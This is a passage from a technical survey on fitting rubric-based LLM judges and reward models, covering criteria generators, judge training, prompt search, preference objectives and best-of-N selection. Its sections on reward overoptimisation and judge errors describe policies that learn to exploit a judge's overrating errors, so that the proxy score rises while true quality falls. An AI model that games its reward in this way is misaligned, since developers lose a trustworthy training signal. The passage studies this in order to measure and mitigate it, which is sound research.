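| Prompt and reward for the generator | Valid criteria sets | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt, no dealbreaker | 33% | 38.9% | 67.6% |
| Main prompt | 23% | 37.9% | 69.5% |
| Main prompt, margin | 67% | 37.2% | 66.9% |
| Main prompt, margin and format | 99% | 46.0% | 69.3% |

The generator in the second row was almost certainly trained, although the row looks like an untrained generator with a good prompt. Li and colleagues say that more than 85% of criteria sets were valid at the start for all versions, and that this version fell to 23% by step 1,000, which could happen only through training. Its reward was apparently 1 or 0, depending on whether the preferred answer scored higher. It produced the best policy in the table, even though more than three quarters of its criteria sets were malformed by the end.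 The margin and format rewards clearly improve the criteria as measured by RewardBench 2, but on this evidence they aren't necessary for a good policy.

Changing the judge also has little effect on the policy. With a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 22.1%, no better than guessing, yet the policy averaged 67.9%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 67.6% and the policy averaged 69.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the criteria matters more than the judge's ability. Another possible explanation is that the policy's benchmark scores change little with the reward unless the reward is harmful, as the Skywork reward seems to have been.

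The criteria transfer to some other judges. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 62.4% with the trained generator's criteria and 39.7% with the untrained one's. An OLMo judge gained 3.4 points on RewardBench 2, while a Mistral judge lost 1.4 points on it but gained 11.1 on JudgeBench. Part of what the generator learned is therefore probably specific to how Qwen models use criteria. Training with five small judges at once raised the OLMo judge's JudgeBench average from 40.2% to 46.2% in one version and lowered it to 31.1% in another. Every version produced a weaker policy than training with the single judge did.

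The generator also did better than GPT-4.1 on medical questions, which its training prompts did not target. Its criteria ordered 58.4% of answer pairs the way expert criteria did, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's. Both figures are close to chance, perhaps because the judge that applied the criteria had only 1.7 billion parameters.

### Training the judge as well

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the judge along with the generator in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their method, Rubric-ARM, trains two Qwen3-8B models on labeled preference pairs. The generator writes criteria from the prompt, the judge compares the two responses, and both models receive a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label. The judge receives an additional reward for addressing every criterion before giving its verdict.

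If the judge samples its verdict, the expected reward for a pair is Σ_R g(R ∣ x) P_R(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x), the probability that the judge picks the preferred output. The method therefore maximizes the average probability rather than the average log-probability, and the first section showed that these two objectives can favor different judges. To update the generator, Xu and colleagues take a single verdict at temperature zero, so the reward is the number of correct verdicts.

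Both models start with supervised training on synthetic examples, as in *OpenRubrics* (2025). The generator in that paper learns to reproduce written criteria from the prompt alone. Across ten reward benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9% when prompted for both roles and 70.1% after supervised training, while Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%. Supervised training therefore accounts for 11.2 of the 15.9 points that Rubric-ARM gains over prompting.

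Updating both models at once is unstable, because each is learning against a moving target. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate, and they explain why the judge should go first by comparing the noise in the two gradients. Let u be the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled text and p the judge's chance of being right. When the criteria are fixed, the variance of the judge's gradient estimate is:

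p(1 − p)‖u‖²

The generator's gradient has a term of the same form, which is largest when the judge is right half the time. It also has a second term, the variance of p·u across the criteria sets the generator might write. Both terms are large early in training, because the judge is unreliable and the generator explores widely. Caching one criteria set per prompt while the judge trains removes the second term.

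The proof that the generator's gradients are noisier than the judge's assumes that they aren't much smaller. It also leaves out GRPO's comparison with the group average, which removes some of the noise. Its conclusion is still consistent with the experiment, in which average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.4% when the generator was trained first. About 70% of that drop came from one benchmark subset that tests precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%.

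Training the judge makes a good fit weaker evidence about the criteria, because the judge can learn the annotators' preferences directly. The training still produces a useful reward. In the DPO comparison from the previous section, labels from Rubric-ARM gave a style-adjusted win rate of 59.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with 57.0% for Auto-Rubric, although different teams trained the two policies. Li and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM's released models, without further training, as the reward for their own policy. The released models scored 56.1% on RewardBench 2, well above EvoLM's generator, but the policy trained with them averaged 67.5%.

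### Searching over wording without training

Developers can also leave every network unchanged and have a language model rewrite the judge's instructions. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into blocks and marks which ones can change. At each step, a critic model reads results on a small batch and describes what each block does well and badly. Another model then proposes edits. The method scores each new version on a fixed validation set and keeps the best few versions, old or new. It can reserve a place for a version with a different parent, so the search doesn't narrow to near-copies of one prompt.

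They tested this on a judge prompt for HelpSteer2, where people rated responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The objective was the average rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones, not a preference likelihood. Across six judges, the handwritten prompt had a correlation of 0.555, and the prompt found by the best search method had 0.674. Drawing up to 15 rewrites at once and keeping the best gave at most 0.546 on average, below the handwritten prompt.

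The 0.674 is somewhat inflated, because it was measured on the same 400 examples the search used to select prompts. In a sentiment classification experiment, the selected prompt beat the original by 5.9 points on the validation set but by only 0.1 on new data. The HelpSteer2 gain is probably too large to be mostly luck, but only a separate test set could show how much of it holds on new data.

Since the result is a single document, a person can check it rule by rule. One rule requires the judge to name a specific central claim that is false before giving a 3, and otherwise to give at least a 4. Another forbids lowering the overall score for simple language or brevity. That second rule may be sensible, but the metric covers only the five separate ratings, so it did not directly reward the search for adopting a rule about the overall score.

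The three methods have very different requirements. The judge-call counts in the table are estimates based on the published settings. For SPLICE, the estimate assumes four prompts with three edits each, as in some of its other experiments.

| | EvoLM | Rubric-ARM | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts only; the policy supplies the pairs | Labeled pairs from *OpenRubrics* | 400 rated responses for selection, 64 per step for criticism |
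| What changes | Weights of the generator and policy | Weights of the generator and judge | Text of one prompt |
| Compute | 64 H100 GPUs, about 770,000 calls to a small judge | Three rounds of training for two 8-billion-parameter models | No training, about 4,800 judge calls per step |
| What people can read | About three criteria for each prompt | Criteria for each prompt and the judge's explanations | All the instructions the judge will use |

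Developers can read the criteria a trained generator writes for each prompt, but the rule that produces them is in its weights, so developers who have inspected its criteria for a thousand prompts may still not know what it will write for the next one. Searching over the wording of criteria is more practical when developers have a few hundred labels and need to approve the criteria in advance. A trained generator makes more sense when prompts vary so much that few shared criteria would apply to any one of them.

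## From a fitted judge to a trained model

Developers usually fit a judge in order to train a policy with it. They then hold the judge and its criteria fixed and adjust the policy until its outputs tend to win the judge's comparisons.

### One objective with three common forms

The first section described the general objective of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in words. In symbols, it is:

maximise over π:  E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ ∣ x))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

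The policy π writes y, a fixed distribution μ supplies the comparison output y′, and E averages over both and over the prompts. Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. P is the true human preference in the theory and the judge's estimate of it in practice. For a given prompt, the best policy is:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/τ) / Z,  where g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ ∣ x)) over y′

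This is the solution from the section on Bradley–Terry, with g in place of the reward and τ in place of β.

If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ ∣ x)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Its average over y′ is r(y) minus a constant that doesn't affect the policy. Standard reward training is therefore the log-odds case, and DPO has the same optimum. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, g is the win rate. The third choice, the logarithm, comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which uses it with a single comparison output per prompt.

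| Ψ(q) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 | As q nears 1 | As q nears 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)) | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | No limit | No limit |
| Identity, q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithm, log q | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0 | No limit |

Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the log-odds, more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 does, although it adds only 9 wins per hundred comparisons instead of 40. This happens because the denominator of the odds is 1 − q, the chance of losing. Near certainty, each halving of that chance adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, so the log-odds can grow without limit.

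In the egg example, suppose the reference policy writes the short answer and the essay equally often. The short answer beats a fixed comparison answer with probability 0.8, and the essay beats it with probability 0.3. At τ = 1, the trained policy writes the short answer 62% of the time under the identity, 73% under the logarithm and 90% under the log-odds. A smaller τ would raise all three percentages, so it matters more which differences in win probability each function rewards most. Wang and colleagues compare two outputs that beat the comparison output with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. At τ = 1, log-odds training multiplies the relative probability of the second by 10, while the logarithm multiplies it by 1.01. A learned judge probably can't reliably distinguish two such outputs, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

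With the logarithm and τ = 1, the trained policy is exactly the reference policy conditioned on its output beating the comparison output. The logarithm can also combine criteria, because if judgments on separate criteria are independent, their log-probabilities add up to the log-probability that an output is good on all of them. Suppose one output has probabilities of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, and another has 0.99 and 0.45. Their summed log-odds are equal, so training on log-odds favors neither, while training on log-probabilities favors the balanced output by a factor of 1.8. When Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for both qualities, the logarithm gave larger improvements than the log-odds at every strength of the KL penalty.

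### When the penalty stops working

Suppose there are only two outputs, people always prefer the first, and both the reference policy and μ choose them equally often. The log-odds are infinite, so the best policy always writes the first output, however large τ is. Under the identity, the average win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and the policy writes the first output with probability σ(0.5/τ). That is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, so developers can still use τ to control how far the policy moves from the reference. The logarithm is bounded only from above, so it also gives the second output zero probability.

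People's preferences are rarely unanimous, but a small sample of annotators will often agree. If four people in five prefer the short egg answer, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. With a single annotator per pair, every observed frequency is 0 or 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model reduces this problem in practice, because developers regularise it, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

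Their alternative applies the identity directly to recorded pairs. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of writing y⁺ instead of y⁻. The loss for a pair is:

(h − 1/(2τ))²

DPO can keep lowering its loss by increasing h without limit, but the new loss is smallest at a finite h. At τ = 1 that value is 0.5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred output by 1.65. In tests with three possible outputs and no language models, DPO moved to a policy that always chose the output that had never lost a comparison at every τ, while training with the new loss did not.

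The three functions can also disagree about which output is best. Suppose μ supplies two comparison outputs equally often. Output A beats them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.4, and output B beats each with probability 0.8. A has the higher average log-odds (2.10 against 1.39), but B has the higher win rate (80% against 69.5%). Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry, with no KL penalty, every strictly increasing Ψ has the same best policy, whatever the comparison outputs. Outside Bradley–Terry, the choice of μ matters. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies the identity case because its explicit solution separates the effect of μ from that of the reference policy.

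The choice of Ψ may matter less than how well the model is optimised. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that directly optimise a win rate did worse than theory suggests because their objectives are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted the results better than the choice of objective did.

### Why a good fit can still give a poor policy

The preference likelihood is an average over recorded pairs, but the policy generates new outputs, which change during training. A judge can be accurate on the recorded pairs and unreliable on the new outputs. Training also selects for the judge's overrating errors, because it makes an output more probable if the judge overrates it, just as it does if the output is good.

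The second effect occurs even if the kind of output doesn't change. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise both normally distributed with variance 1. The judge then orders 75% of pairs correctly. If it picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, the winner's score is on average 3.55 above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.77 above the mean, because picking the highest score also favors answers whose noise is high.

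More selection can make true quality fall, which noise of this kind cannot cause because it only shrinks the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each small model and measured the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell while the small model's own score kept rising, a pattern called reward overoptimisation.

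Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The gold score's gain followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling:  d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning:  d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and continue to do so after it stops helping.

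Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data also helped. A KL penalty made training stop at a smaller distance but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping early. This result may depend on the training settings. Another remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's current outputs and refit the judge. If the constants stay the same and the distances add across rounds, splitting training into k such rounds increases the final gold score by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from the curve but did not test it.

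"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports weak support for the hypothesis that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. This result favors the likelihood objective. The held-out loss is the negative log-likelihood of the preferences, so among reward models of one family, trained on the same kind of data, a better fit may well predict a better policy.

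Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to the win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length during training did not prevent win rates from declining.

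### Accuracy and reward variance

A judge can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores across the current policy's outputs for a prompt. Equal rewards give no direction for an update, as with the criteria generator in the previous section. If nearly all the outputs get almost the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the judge ranks them all correctly.

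As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. So training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast if it gives one good output a much higher score than the rest. The proof of this second result treats each output's probability as a separate parameter, which isn't true of a language model.

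To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models. An existing reward model supplied the true preferences. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own outputs and how many from UltraFeedback:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
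|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on recorded pairs can be very misleading. Of the three trained models, the one in the third row is the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the outputs it will score.

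After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations cover only a handful of reward models, and the negative one partly reflects the deliberately compressed model in the fourth row. In the first few passes, training on some of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the gains from these models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse.

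High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy.

Unlike accuracy, likelihood depends on the size of score gaps, so it would reveal a judge whose scores are all too close together. It might still not reveal a judge that gives the recorded outputs widely different scores but the policy's usual outputs nearly the same score, and changing the temperature would not correct that.

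### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling involves no training, so reward variance doesn't matter, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for it. It therefore tests only whether a judge can find the best answer to a given prompt. Landesberg ran this test on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 405-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each answer also had a stored reference score. The main measure was:

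recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks)

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery was only 21.0%, even though the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The judge found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), which doesn't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27.

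Other judges scored the answers to 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Preference likelihood avoids part of this problem because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, but easy pairs can still inflate it. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, even though the model was no better at choosing among the original four answers.

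Direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on the 7,000 pairs from an earlier section, where it broke most of the ties. In a stricter test, where judges compared all six pairs among four answers, recovery was lower with direct comparison than with separate scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. The figures depend on the setup, since GPT-5's 79.8% is far from its 21.0% in the main experiment.

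A policy in training generates several answers of its own to each prompt. The test closest to this situation used four answers from a single Llama model, and GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was only 2.2%. The test had 24 prompts, so it is weak evidence that choosing among one model's answers is harder.

### Better judgments and better policies

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both the quality of a judge's verdicts and the quality of the policies trained with them. They trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted criteria. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on four test sets, which gives 16 comparisons for each change in how the judge answers.

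The first change was to replace true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings won 7 of 8 comparisons, even though in all four settings they agreed less with labels from three stronger models than true-or-false verdicts did. The agreement measure gives partial credit to ratings that are nearly right, so the scores for ratings and verdicts aren't perfectly comparable.

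Zhang and colleagues attribute the better policies to the finer scores, which produced fewer ties among the eight answers the policy writes for each question. This fits the theory of reward variance, but another of their results doesn't. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the Qwen3-1.7B policy's answers to medical questions, 69% of answer pairs tied if it gave only verdicts, compared with 35% if it wrote an explanation first. The resulting policies scored almost the same on HealthBench (0.262 and 0.261).

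The judge's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy often rose or fell together. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons among three formats, and the best accuracy in 5 of 8 settings. Judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and gave the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Accuracy is therefore useful for assessing a judge, but small differences in accuracy are a poor basis for choosing between judges.

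The same study found large gains from best-of-N sampling. On average, the judge's pick from 4 answers scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer, and its pick from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. The study found no sign of overoptimisation, but the judge and the grader used the same criteria. If those criteria reward something people don't want, both models will reward it, and the test can't detect the harm.

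### Whether the criteria deserve the credit

Several earlier results suggest that criteria-based judges train better policies than ordinary reward models. A policy trained on Auto-Rubric's labels beat one trained on a Skywork reward model's labels after adjustment for style, and EvoLM's policy beat one trained with a much more accurate Skywork model. But both comparisons change the whole judge, so the gain may come from the language model that reads the criteria rather than from the criteria.

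| Comparison of trained policies | What differs | Same judge model? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric and Skywork | Judge and use of criteria | No |
| EvoLM and Skywork | Judge and use of criteria | No |
| Rubric-ARM and Auto-Rubric | Judge and criteria | No |
| EvoLM with trained and untrained generators | Criteria | Yes |
| Ratings and true-or-false verdicts (Zhang and colleagues) | Form of the verdict | Yes |

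Only the fourth row isolates the effect of the criteria's text, and in that row training the generator had no clear benefit, as the previous section showed. None of the five comparisons is between a policy trained with a judge that reads criteria and a policy trained with the same judge without them. Reconstruction accuracy can't substitute for that experiment, because two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different pairs, and one set of mistakes may be much easier for a policy to exploit.
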